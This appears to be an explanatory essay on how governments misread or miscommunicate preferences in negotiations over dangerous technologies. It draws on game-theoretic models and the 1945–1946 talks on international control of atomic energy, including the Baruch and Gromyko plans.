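# Misunderstood Preferences in International Negotiations over Dangerous Technologies

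## What it means to misread or fail to convey a preference

Governments have negotiated limits on battleships, poison gas and nuclear weapons, and have more recently begun to talk about artificial intelligence. Many such negotiations fail, some because the two sides want incompatible things. In others, at least one government is mistaken about what the technology can do, what the other side wants, or how well it has made its own wishes clear to the other side. Researchers who study misunderstood preferences ask how often these mistakes happen and whether correcting them would have changed the result.

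In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the attempts, mostly between 1943 and 1951, to place atomic energy under international regulation. They asked how likely key actors are to misunderstand the problem or "miscommunicate their preferences", and their history contains many examples of both. Yet they conclude that clearer and better informed policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement in 1945 or 1946, because the United States and the Soviet Union had deeper reasons to refuse one. Talks can therefore fail for other reasons even when a misunderstanding is real and well documented.

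### Three errors and two things that resemble them

A preference ordering is an actor's ranking of the possible outcomes, from best to worst. One government facing a new weapon might rank mutual restraint first and sole possession second, while another might reverse them. The ordering doesn't include expectations, so two governments with the same ranking can behave differently if only one expects its rival to cheat. Private information is what one side knows about itself and the other cannot directly observe, such as the size of its stockpile, the least it would accept in a deal, or its true preference ordering. Misperception is a false belief about another actor's preferences, beliefs or abilities, or about the problem itself.

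Suppose that two invented states, Norland and Estmark, are negotiating over a technique for making viruses more contagious.

| What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|
| A government misreads the technology | Norland rejects a ban because its scientists think Estmark is decades from mastering the technique, when Estmark needs three years. |
| A government misreads its counterpart | Norland's ministers are sure Estmark would cheat on a ban, when Estmark would keep one for as long as Norland did. |
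| A government fails to convey its own wishes | Norland offers to open its laboratories, in wording that Estmark takes for a demand to open Estmark's. |
| A government misrepresents its preferences | Norland wants the weapon and praises a ban in public so that Estmark gets the blame when talks collapse. |
| The interests really conflict | Each side understands the other perfectly, and each would rather race than accept the other's minimum terms. |

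Misreading the technology is the easiest of these to document, because events eventually show who was right. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American wartime bomb project, usually said from late 1945 that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949.

Beliefs about a counterpart are harder to check. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Jervis (1968) drew on diplomatic history and experimental psychology to propose that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He was judging from the cases he knew, not from a count. He explains the tendency partly by suggesting that governments that do not hide their intentions assume others perceive them accurately. A government that knows it means no harm will then struggle to see that a rival may be arming out of fear, and will attribute the arming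 to the rival's own aims. Jervis adds that suspicion may be a sensible policy even where it is usually wrong. If mistakenly trusting an enemy would do far more harm than an unnecessary arms race, a cautious official may prefer to risk the race.

People can fail to convey a wish without any deception, even to others on their own side. In November 1941 Washington warned General Short, at Pearl Harbor, to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside. Short was mainly worried about sabotage and thought the phrase referred to that. Washington wrongly believed that he had seen the decoded Japanese messages that would have made the warning plain. Jervis hypothesizes from this and similar episodes that misunderstanding is likely when sender and receiver have different background concerns and information, and more likely when each assumes that the other shares its own.

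A second example from the same war involves actions instead of words. For about the first eighteen months, Germany, and to a lesser extent Britain, wanted to keep bombing within certain limits. Each knew its own limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and assumed the other side could see them too. Both air forces also bombed less accurately than they believed, so neither knew what damage its raids had done, and the side being bombed could see little sign of the intended restraint in that damage.

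Misrepresentation means deliberately giving a false picture of one's own preferences. To the other side, it can look exactly like a failure to convey them, because both produce a false belief. They differ in the sender's intent, which usually only internal documents can show. Zaidi and Dafoe describe American officials who supported international control of atomic energy while calculating that negotiations would satisfy the public and that the Soviet Union could take the blame if the talks failed. An observer who had only the speeches would have thought the officials were sincere.

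### When a deal exists that neither side can see

Telling a mistake from a real conflict of interest requires asking whether there was a deal both sides would have accepted. The zone of agreement is the set of terms that both would prefer to having no agreement. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the example of two parties dividing $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), and neither should accept less than that in a deal. The zone of agreement is every split that gives each party more than $30, since both would then be better off than if they fought.

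Let the whole prize be worth 1, *p* be the probability that side A would win, and *c*A and *c*B be the two sides' costs of fighting. If both sides are risk-neutral, the zone of agreement includes every division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. The width of the zone is the sum of the two costs, so a zone exists whenever fighting costs something and the parties can divide what they are fighting over. Risk aversion tends to widen it.

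If each side is certain of winning, fighting looks worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 gives both of them $80. An acceptable split still exists, because there is only one true probability of victory, but neither side can see it from its own estimate. Smaller errors can also prevent agreement. If each side puts its own chances at 70 per cent, each will hold out for $50, and only an even split remains. If both are any more confident than that, they will find no terms at all.

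The alternative to an arms-control agreement is more often an arms race than a war, but much of this reasoning still applies. A government that overrates its technical lead will reject terms it should have accepted. Fearon allows that military analysts in different countries may disagree about the effect of a technology because the world is complicated, but he attributes this to limited reasoning ability rather than fully rational disagreement. Under his strict definition, two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate.

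Fearon argues that a lack of information cannot fully explain a damaging failure, since both sides could gain by sharing what they know. He argues that the incentive to misrepresent stops them. A government that overstates its strength or its stubbornness may get a better bargain, and its rival knows this. Summarising the research that followed, Fey and Ramsay write that the two sides must learn about each other before they can identify suitable terms, and that the incentive to misrepresent obstructs this learning. Honest governments suffer too, because their rivals cannot easily tell a true statement of minimum terms from a bluff.

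Unlike a division of money, an arms-control deal also requires monitoring, which has drawbacks of its own. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme in 1946 that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence. If they are right, no terms were acceptable to both, and better communication would mainly have shown the two governments how far apart their positions were.

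### Whose preference?

The imaginary states Norland and Estmark have wishes as a person does, but what outsiders call a real state's preference is often the unsettled result of a dispute among ministries, leaders and legislatures. On some questions, a state may have no single preference to convey.

Suppose Norland must choose between a strict treaty with many inspections, a loose treaty with few, and no treaty. Its foreign ministry wants a treaty and prefers the loose one, which would be easier to negotiate. Its legislature wants the strict treaty but prefers no treaty to a loose one. Its armed forces want no treaty but prefer the loose one to the strict one because it would bring fewer inspectors. Two of the three bodies prefer loose to strict, two prefer strict to none, and two prefer none to loose. Each body's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, a voting paradox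 that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If an Estmark diplomat asks what Norland wants, the answer will depend on which official he asks.

In Jervis's account, governments tend to see other states as more united and coordinated than they are, partly because they see a state's finished policy but little of the bargaining behind it. They also get most of their information from the other state's foreign office, so they mistake its position for that of the whole government. In 1918 the Allied governments wrongly believed that Japan was ready to act in Siberia without American consent, as long as Britain and France agreed. Their ambassadors had been talking mostly to the foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to the minority of Japanese leaders who favoured this. Governments that questioned German diplomats about Nazi foreign policy had a similar problem, because those diplomats generally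 either did not know Hitler's plans or did not sympathise with them.

Subordinates can also cause governments to misread each other. When the United States and Germany tried to settle a quarrel over Samoa in the late 1880s, agents of both countries on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Each therefore saw the other as hostile, even though the leaders of both were trying to reach a settlement.

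### Why technology makes preferences harder to read

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that others are keeping it. They can use their own intelligence services and satellites, which negotiators call national technical means. They can also agree to on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit places where a violation might occur. How much verification an agreement needs, and how much a government can tolerate, depends heavily on the technology.

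Almost every military technology has some civilian use, but the overlap varies in two ways. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. When the two look alike, a government can cheat without hiding the activity, so its partners will want closer inspection. The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector will learn about things the agreement does not cover.

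Warships are easy to tell from merchant ships by their guns, armour and construction, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not need inspectors, even though ships of all kinds were everywhere. In contrast, the same nuclear plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so only inspection can establish which it is doing. But nuclear sites are separate from most other military and industrial activity, and a visitor to one learns little about the rest. Governments accepted intrusive inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also recognised that inspection would let the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, and so give it less reason to attack.

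Negotiations are hardest when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it, and satellites supported everything from missile warning to commercial shipping. When American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet side repeatedly asked to prohibit the American Space Shuttle. The Americans regarded the shuttle as civilian but could not devise an acceptable way to prove it. The talks had stalled over this problem well before the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which would have damaged them anyway. Artificial intelligence seems to pose the same problem, since a military system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and a growing share of both armies and economies relies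 on similar methods.

A government that refuses to admit inspectors may intend to cheat, or it may be willing to keep the agreement but fear for unrelated secrets. Another government that already expects cheating can take the refusal as confirmation, and become more certain without having learned anything about the first government's preferences. Jervis describes a similar mistake from 1940, when Britain and Norway detected German ships heading towards Norway. They expected the ships to break through the blockade into the Atlantic and took their course as confirmation, although it was equally consistent with the invasion that followed.

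### Four questions and the evidence that would answer them

Any past negotiation over a dangerous technology is open to the same four questions:

1. What did each side want?
2. What did the other side believe it wanted?
3. Where did the gap between the two come from?
4. Was there an agreement that both would have preferred to the outcome?

Answering the first two questions requires records from both governments, preferably minutes, cables and intelligence estimates that officials wrote before they knew the outcome. Public speeches are weaker evidence because they may misrepresent a government's preferences. For many negotiations, the records are much fuller for one side than the other. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the relative scarcity of historical work on the Soviet side limited their analysis, and the same difficulty affects any claim about what a closed government actually preferred.

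Identifying the source of the gap takes more inference. Jervis warned against assuming that people who turned out to be wrong had reasoned badly. Churchill, who was right about Hitler, fitted ambiguous information into his existing beliefs much as Chamberlain did. The evidence available at the time of a decision may support the wrong view as strongly as the right one. A false belief recorded in the archives is evidence of misperception, but whether it is also evidence of carelessness depends on what officials could have known.

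The fourth question is about the zone of agreement. In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, Larson (1997) defines a missed opportunity as a situation with at least one alternative that the parties preferred, or would have preferred, to nonagreement. The words "would have" cover cases in which a side turned down terms because it misjudged them. They also make it hard to test a claim that an opportunity was missed, since a historian has to judge what leaders would have chosen if they had held different beliefs. The claim is stronger if documents show that the sides' minimum terms overlapped.

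A case in which somebody corrected the error during the talks is even better evidence. If the parties then moved towards agreement, the misunderstanding was probably holding them up; if they didn't, a conflict of interest is more likely. This inference is imperfect because leaders and military balances may change in the same months. Governments sometimes make such corrections through a back channel, an unofficial or secret line of communication in which an envoy can state a minimum position without committing to it in public. But when only part of each government knows what was said there, other officials may misread the next formal message.

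## How misread preferences change the outcome of a game

Whether correcting a mistaken belief would have changed a negotiation depends on how each side would have acted on the correction. Game theorists work this out by listing the players, their choices, and their payoffs, which are numbers showing how much each player values each possible result. Suppose Norland and Estmark must each decide whether to turn their virus technique into a weapon, without knowing the other's decision. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to be the only one to arm. Each cell gives Norland's payoff first and Estmark's second.

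| | Estmark restrains | Estmark arms |
|---|---|---|
| Norland restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Norland arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Estmark holds back, Norland gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If Estmark arms, Norland gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. Arming is a point better either way, and Estmark has the same payoffs, so both arm and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Learning more about Estmark would not change Norland's choice. To get 3 each, the two governments would need an agreement that made secret arming difficult or expensive. *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015) uses the same figures for a cyber arms race between two nations.

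Swapping the two highest payoffs produces an assurance game, in which each side likes mutual restraint best.

| | Estmark restrains | Estmark arms |
|---|---|---|
| Norland restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Norland arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Norland now wants to do whatever Estmark does, so its best choice depends on what it expects Estmark to do. Let *p* be the probability that Norland assigns to Estmark's restraint. Restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/2, so Norland does better by restraining if it thinks Estmark is more likely to restrain than to arm.

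The payoff for facing an armed rival without the weapon may be much lower than assumed here. If the weapon would let a sole owner dictate terms, the payoff for restraining alone might be −5 instead of 1. Restraint would then be worth 9*p* − 5, while arming would still be worth 2 + *p*, so the threshold would rise to 7/8. By restraining, Norland gains one point if Estmark also restrains and loses seven if Estmark arms, so it needs odds of at least seven to one that Estmark will restrain. If each government thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to restrain, each values restraint at 2.2 and arming at 2.8, so both arm.

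This is a mild case of a perceptual dilemma, in which both sides have assurance-game preferences but each believes the other would exploit its restraint. (The psychologist Scott Plous surveyed politicians to find out whether the Cold War arms race was one.) An outsider who saw only the two arsenals could not tell a perceptual dilemma from a prisoner's dilemma. But Norland and Estmark would both show restraint if each one's confidence in the other rose from 80 to 90 per cent, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma even complete confidence would make no difference.

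### How a small doubt spreads

In that example, each government thought the other was 80 per cent likely to hold back, but both armed. If Norland's ministers had worked through the calculation from Estmark's side, they would have seen that Estmark was about to arm, which would have given them more reason to arm too. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) formalised this kind of reasoning in *Arms Races and Negotiations* and found that a small chance of facing a government determined to arm can be enough to make every government arm.

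In their model, each government has its own cost of acquiring the weapon, *c*, which may be financial, political or moral. It knows its own cost but not the other's. If neither side arms, each gets 0. A government that stays unarmed while the other arms loses *d*. A government that arms pays *c*, and also gains a small amount μ if the other is unarmed. Writing *q* for the probability that the other side arms, a government should arm if

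*c* ≤ (1 − *q*)μ + *qd*.

The right-hand side is the average benefit of arming, which is the gain μ if the rival restrains itself and the avoided loss *d* if the rival arms.

Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.9, *d* is 1 and μ is 0.05. A government with a cost below 0.05 will arm whatever the other does. These committed armers make up 5.6 per cent of possible governments, and the rest have assurance-game preferences. Every government therefore knows that its rival has at least a 5.6 per cent chance of arming. With that value of *q*, the right-hand side is 0.103, so governments with costs up to that level arm too. The share that arms is now 11.4 per cent, which raises the cut-off again. The share then grows to 17.6, 24.1 and 31.0 per cent, passes half at the eighth step and reaches everyone at the thirteenth. These are steps in a minister's reasoning and take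 no time, so all of them can happen without either government building a weapon.

Whether the chain runs that far depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of possible governments with costs below *c*. The condition is that *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* at every cost. Suppose a government with cost *c* expects all those with lower costs to arm. If it does not arm, its average loss is *F*(*c*)*d*, so it will arm too if that loss is at least *c*. When this holds at every cost, the chain continues through every possible government. It holds in the example because *F*(*c*) is *c*/0.9, which is always more than *c*.

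If low-cost governments were much rarer, with *F*(*c*) = (*c*/0.9)², the chain would begin with 0.3 per cent of governments and stop before reaching 0.4 per cent. Everyone arming would still be an equilibrium (no government could gain by changing only its own choice), but it would no longer be the only one. The condition therefore requires considerable uncertainty about how strongly the other side dislikes arming. With that much uncertainty, a government may be unable to rely on its rival's restraint even if it is almost sure how the rival *ranks* the outcomes.

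Jervis had earlier used the stag hunt in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to analyse how the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. According to Baliga and Sjöström, he blamed the resulting arms races partly on governments that failed to understand this process. The governments in Baliga and Sjöström's model understand it perfectly, and nobody in the worked example holds a false belief, since the estimate of 5.6 per cent is correct. The trouble comes from private information, and arises only if both governments have it. If Estmark's cost became public and was above 0.103, as it would be 89 per cent of the time, there would be an equilibrium in which Estmark and every type of Norland except a committed armer chose restraint. Openness by one government could therefore be enough to avoid an arms race, provided that the other could believe it.

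### When talk is cheap

Estmark could announce that it had no wish to arm. That would be cheap talk, meaning a statement that isn't binding and has no direct effect on payoffs. Every government wants its rival not to arm, whatever it plans to do itself. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is certain under the obvious scheme, in which governments with low costs of arming admit to being hawks and the others call themselves doves. A self-declared hawk would provoke its rival to arm, so the governments most eager to arm would start calling themselves doves.

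They found a stranger arrangement that does work. Both governments speak at the same moment and then decide whether to arm. With the numbers above, it looks like this:

| Type of government | Cost of arming | Share | Message | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.233 | 26% | "Dove" | Arms |
| Fairly tough | 0.233 to 0.351 | 13% | "Hawk" | Restrains if the other also said "hawk"; otherwise arms |
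| Normal | Above 0.351 | 61% | "Dove" | Restrains if the other also said "dove"; otherwise arms |

A very tough government claims to be a dove because this gives it a 61 per cent chance of facing an unarmed rival. A fairly tough one cares most about not being unarmed against an armed rival, so it calls itself a hawk, which ensures that both sides make the same choice, even if that is often to arm. Normal governments take a risk by restraining after two dove messages. The chance that the other side is lying is then about 30 per cent, and by the arming rule it is worth arming only at a cost below 0.333. Every normal government has a higher cost than that.

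Without talk, both sides always arm. With talk, both restrain 39 per cent of the time, only one arms 32 per cent of the time, and both arm 29 per cent of the time. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of an arms race falls towards zero as committed armers become rarer. It falls slowly, though. If μ is 0.005, so that only one government in 180 is a committed armer, both sides restrain 66 per cent of the time and only one arms 26 per cent of the time. Even then, some normal governments are cheated. In any equilibrium where an arms race isn't certain, committed armers must sometimes arm against a peaceful rival, because they will never reveal what they are.

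The result assumes that the two governments' costs are unrelated, that both sides interpret the messages in the same way, and that neither has a large advantage in striking first. A large first-strike advantage would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, where talk is useless. Even when the assumptions hold, there is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages. Baliga and Sjöström offer historical parallels, citing Britain as a sincere dove when it tried to avert a naval race with Germany in 1912, and Hitler as an insincere one when he agreed in 1935 to limit his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. Such labels are easy to apply in hindsight. In 1935 the British knew that Hitler might be insincere, and decided that trusting him was worth the risk.

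Fearon reached a bleaker conclusion about talk because the parties in his model are dividing something up. In his $100 example, each side has an even chance of victory and fighting costs A $20. Suppose A can now seize a share, leaving B to accept the rest or fight, and that fighting costs B either $10 or $30, which only B knows. Fighting is worth $40 to B in the first case and $20 in the second. If A takes $60, B accepts either way. If A takes $80, B accepts if its cost is $30 and fights if its cost is $10, and fighting is worth $30 to A. If A thinks the higher cost is 80 per cent likely, taking $80 is worth $70 on average, so A does best by running a one-in-five risk of war.

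B can't avoid that war by telling A that its cost is only $10, because a B with a cost of $30 would also want A to take less and would say the same thing. A therefore learns nothing from the message and takes $80 anyway. In the arms race, by contrast, most governments want to match what the other side does, and this shared interest allows their messages to carry some information.

Fearon's main example is July 1914. On July 21, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", so an honest warning would have sounded the same as a bluff in Berlin. Meanwhile, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not want to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how far Germany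 supported Austria and avoided asking London directly what it would do. As a result, Fearon suggests, the British foreign secretary may not have realized until July 29 that Germany needed a stronger warning.

Between full disclosure and silence, a government can sometimes tell part of the truth. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different aims. They showed that in equilibrium the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that the advice becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.)

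Suppose Norland's scientists know how dangerous a technique is, on a scale from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely. Estmark has to decide how strict the joint safety rules should be. Estmark wants strictness to equal danger, and Norland wants the rules ten points stricter. If Estmark believed exact figures, Norland would add ten to each, so Estmark can't believe them. But Norland can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 30. Estmark then sets the rules at the middle of the reported range, 65 or 15. When the danger is exactly 30, Norland would like rules of 40, which is 25 points from either setting, so it has nothing to gain by lying. At any other value, the true report brings the rules closer to what Norland wants than a false one would. If the two sides differed by only two points, Norland could credibly distinguish as many as five ranges. If they differed by 25 or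 more, it could convey nothing about the danger.

### Making a statement believable

One way to avoid misreading is to offer evidence that the other side can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a family of models, begun in 1981, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In these models, silence tends to count against the sender, because a sender with good news would want to show it. Inspections make an arms negotiation more like these models, but only partly, because a government may also keep inspectors out to protect unrelated secrets.

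A costly signal is an action that an actor with different preferences would be unwilling to copy. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing forces abroad and making public commitments that would hurt a leader at home if they proved false. These can show that a government is willing to fight, but they can also cause the war they were meant to prevent, since mobilisation is convincing partly because it is dangerous.

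A government that wants to show goodwill needs a different kind of signal. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) studied when costly gestures can build trust. His main result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

The payoffs in the two opening tables show why the condition matters. Suppose a gesture by Norland would persuade Estmark to restrain instead of arming. A trustworthy Norland, with assurance-game preferences, would gain two points, moving from 2 to 4. An untrustworthy Norland, with prisoner's dilemma preferences, would gain the same two points by arming against an unarmed Estmark. Each would give up as much as two points to make the gesture, so it would prove nothing. Now suppose the gesture is dismantling the laboratory that a secret programme would need, and that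 this reduces the payoff for arming alone to 3. An untrustworthy Norland would then give up at most one point. If dismantling the laboratory means losing one and a half points, only a trustworthy government will do it. Even a large sacrifice is convincing only if an untrustworthy government would lose more than it gained by making it. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, a laboratory test of Kydd's model, strongly supported the direction of the effects he predicted.

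### Playing different games

In the cases so far, both governments have understood the situation apart from some fact about the other side. In 1977, Bennett coined the term hypergame for a conflict in which each player analyses a different game. Kovach and colleagues explain that a player may be wrong about the others' preferences, the actions open to them, or even who is taking part.

Suppose Norland and Estmark both have assurance-game preferences. Estmark knows this and takes it for granted that Norland does too. But Norland is sure that Estmark has prisoner's dilemma preferences, and so analyses this game:

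| | Estmark restrains | Estmark arms |
|---|---|---|
| Norland restrains | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Norland arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Norland believes it is in a game where Estmark is bound to arm, so Norland arms. Estmark believes it is in a game where mutual restraint is the natural result, so Estmark holds back. Norland gets a payoff of 3 instead of the 2 it expected, and Estmark gets 1 instead of 4. Neither side expected this outcome, though each reasoned correctly from its beliefs.

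The aftermath may be worse. In Estmark's game, a government that expected restraint would never give up a payoff of 4 for a payoff of 3, so Estmark is likely to conclude that Norland wanted to arm alone all along. If Estmark arms next time, Norland will take this as confirmation of its original suspicion, and both governments will have misread each other.

An error about the available actions can be harder to notice. Kovach and colleagues give an abstract example in which one player sees two options for each side and the other sees three. Norland might think that Estmark can only build the weapon or abstain, while Estmark is considering a secret programme inside a vaccine institute. Norland could then be right about every preference it asked about and still be surprised by what Estmark does.

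*Aristotle's fallacy* (Giesen and Bennett, 1979) applied the method to a case of misperception in the oil shipping business, and others have used it to explain decisions in past wars that looked irrational. The method is so flexible that an analyst who knows how a conflict ended can nearly always invent a pair of perceived games that makes both sides look rational. Such an explanation is useful only if minutes or cables show that officials saw the game that way.

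### Spirals and deterrence

During the Cold War, Western analysts disagreed about which game the Soviet Union was playing. Spiral theorists thought that arms races and wars grew out of mutual fear, so a threat would make a frightened rival arm and a concession would calm it. Supporters of deterrence thought that wars begin when an aggressor doubts that anyone will resist, so they considered concessions dangerous and firm threats safe. Jervis argued that the real disagreement between the two camps was over Soviet intentions, rather than values, methods or their general view of international relations. He complained that the spiral theorists offered little evidence for their assumption that the Soviet Union was basically content with the status quo.

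The same concession can have opposite effects because rivals respond differently to the same belief. Estmark, for example, could be fearful or opportunistic.

| Result | Payoff to a fearful Estmark | Payoff to an opportunistic Estmark |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 3 |
| Estmark arms alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 1 |
| Estmark restrains alone | 1 | 2 |

The fearful Estmark has the assurance-game payoffs, and restrains if it thinks Norland is at least 50 per cent likely to restrain. The opportunistic Estmark would like to arm alone but fears a contest with an armed Norland, a pattern game theorists call chicken. It arms if it thinks Norland is more than 50 per cent likely to restrain. Suppose Norland publicly cancels a weapons programme, and Estmark's estimate of Norland's restraint rises from 40 to 60 per cent. A fearful Estmark will switch from arming to restraining, while an opportunistic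 one will switch from restraining to arming. An Estmark with prisoner's dilemma preferences arms in either case, so Norland can't identify a frightened rival just by seeing that it has armed.

Threats also depend on reading the other side's preferences correctly, so Norland's ministers might be wrong to conclude that firmness is safer when they are unsure. Jervis gives examples in *Deterrence and Perception*. Theodore Roosevelt once warned the two sides in a Cuban conflict that he would send in troops if they raided American property. Both sides believed that American intervention would help them, so they began harassing Americans and their property. In the 1960s, American officials worked hard to convince North Vietnam that they would wage a long and punishing war, but the North was willing to fight that war because it valued reunification more than they had realized. Jervis thinks that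 mistakes about what a rival values probably cause fewer failures of deterrence than mistakes about whether a threat is credible, but he admits that the evidence is hard to interpret.

Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that their model cannot settle this argument, because it assumes that distrust is the problem. Deterrence theorists could reply that an arms race sometimes prevents a war by making it too damaging to start.

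### What the models leave out

Apart from hypergames, these models mostly assume that both sides know which game they are playing. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the governments know how much each would lose by going without the weapon, and are unsure only of each other's costs. With a new technology, they may disagree about that loss. The larger a government thinks it is, the more confident it must be that the other side will hold back before it does so itself. If Norland thought the weapon decisive and Estmark thought it a minor novelty, Norland could arm while Estmark did not, even if they ranked the outcomes identically and trusted each other equally. Norland would also have to guess how Estmark rated the weapon.

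The game also represents each government as a single player with settled preferences. In the earlier example, the majority preferences of the foreign ministry, legislature and armed forces ran in a circle, so one column of a payoff table could not represent them. Baliga and Sjöström mention the related problem that extremists who dislike the talks may riot, frighten the other country's leader into arming, and gain from the escalation.

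Most of the games above are played once, but governments meet repeatedly and remember what happened. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) reviews models of longer relationships, in which the outcome depends on who knows about a mistake. Public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones can trap both sides in conflict. If memories are short, conflict may recur in cycles.

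Even a complete model might not explain why a particular negotiation failed. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that the conditions he identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a given dispute then leads to fighting is close to random. Private information and reasons to bluff are present in nearly every arms negotiation, including the successful ones, so finding them in the records of a failed one is weak evidence that they caused the failure.

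Mistakes can also discourage arming. An opportunistic Estmark that overestimates Norland's readiness to arm will hold back when it would otherwise have armed. The political scientist Eric Grynaviski has argued that real governments have sometimes cooperated because they misunderstood each other.

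## The Baruch Plan and international control of atomic energy, 1945–1949

Between 1944 and 1946, American scientists and officials drew up several plans for the international control of atomic energy. The most modest involved little more than sharing scientific papers, while the most ambitious would have given a United Nations agency every uranium mine in the world. None took effect. The United States kept its bombs, and the Soviet Union tested one of its own in August 1949.

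The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was among the first to urge political leaders to consider international control of atomic energy. He pressed Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open negotiations. In a July 1944 memorandum, he warned of an arms race but said nothing specific about inspection, stages or the disposal of weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impact, but that the main effect was to make Roosevelt think he might be a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

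Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, misjudged the Soviet government more directly. In December 1944 he wanted a "real quid pro quo" for any atomic information, such as a more liberal Soviet political system. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a complete misunderstanding of Soviet preferences. By September 1945 Stimson had dropped this demand and proposed a covenant instead. The Soviet Union would not develop the bomb, and the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bombs it had. He explained this to the Cabinet so unclearly that some colleagues thought he wanted to give the Russians the bomb.

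In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, wrote the first plan with definite stages. Governments would exchange basic scientific knowledge, then admit inspectors and reveal their facilities, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful purposes. In December the State Department relaxed the sequence so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete, and presented the plan to the Soviet government in Moscow. Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946.

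A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority then produced a much more detailed plan, written mostly by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory. The committee thought inspection would not be enough, so it proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving governments with research and power stations. The authority would also do its own weapons research. Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the committee thought a body that only policed others would know too little to recognise a threat. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs last, and the committee set no date for it to stop making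 them. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee deliberately left out enforcement and the veto.

### Two plans in opposite order

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier with friends in Congress, to present an American plan. Baruch added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and returned mining and refining to private companies. He also made a survey of Soviet resources one of the first steps. On June 14, 1946, he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that put the steps in the opposite order.

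| | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of raw materials | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Production stops, and disposal begins, once controls and punishments are working | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Checking | An international authority manages dangerous plants and inspects or licenses the rest | One committee organises exchanges of information and another sees that states keep the treaty |
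| Punishment | International, including possible atomic attack, with no veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own laws; the veto stays |

Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs only after a system of control had been "agreed upon and put into effective operation", according to the text that Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, sent home in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. Gromyko's timetable gave governments three months to destroy their stocks and six to pass laws against violations, according to the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

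*Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs for most of the transition to international control. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, raised a similar objection from inside the government. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch, he said, was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have collected the information and then withdrawn, having given up very little.

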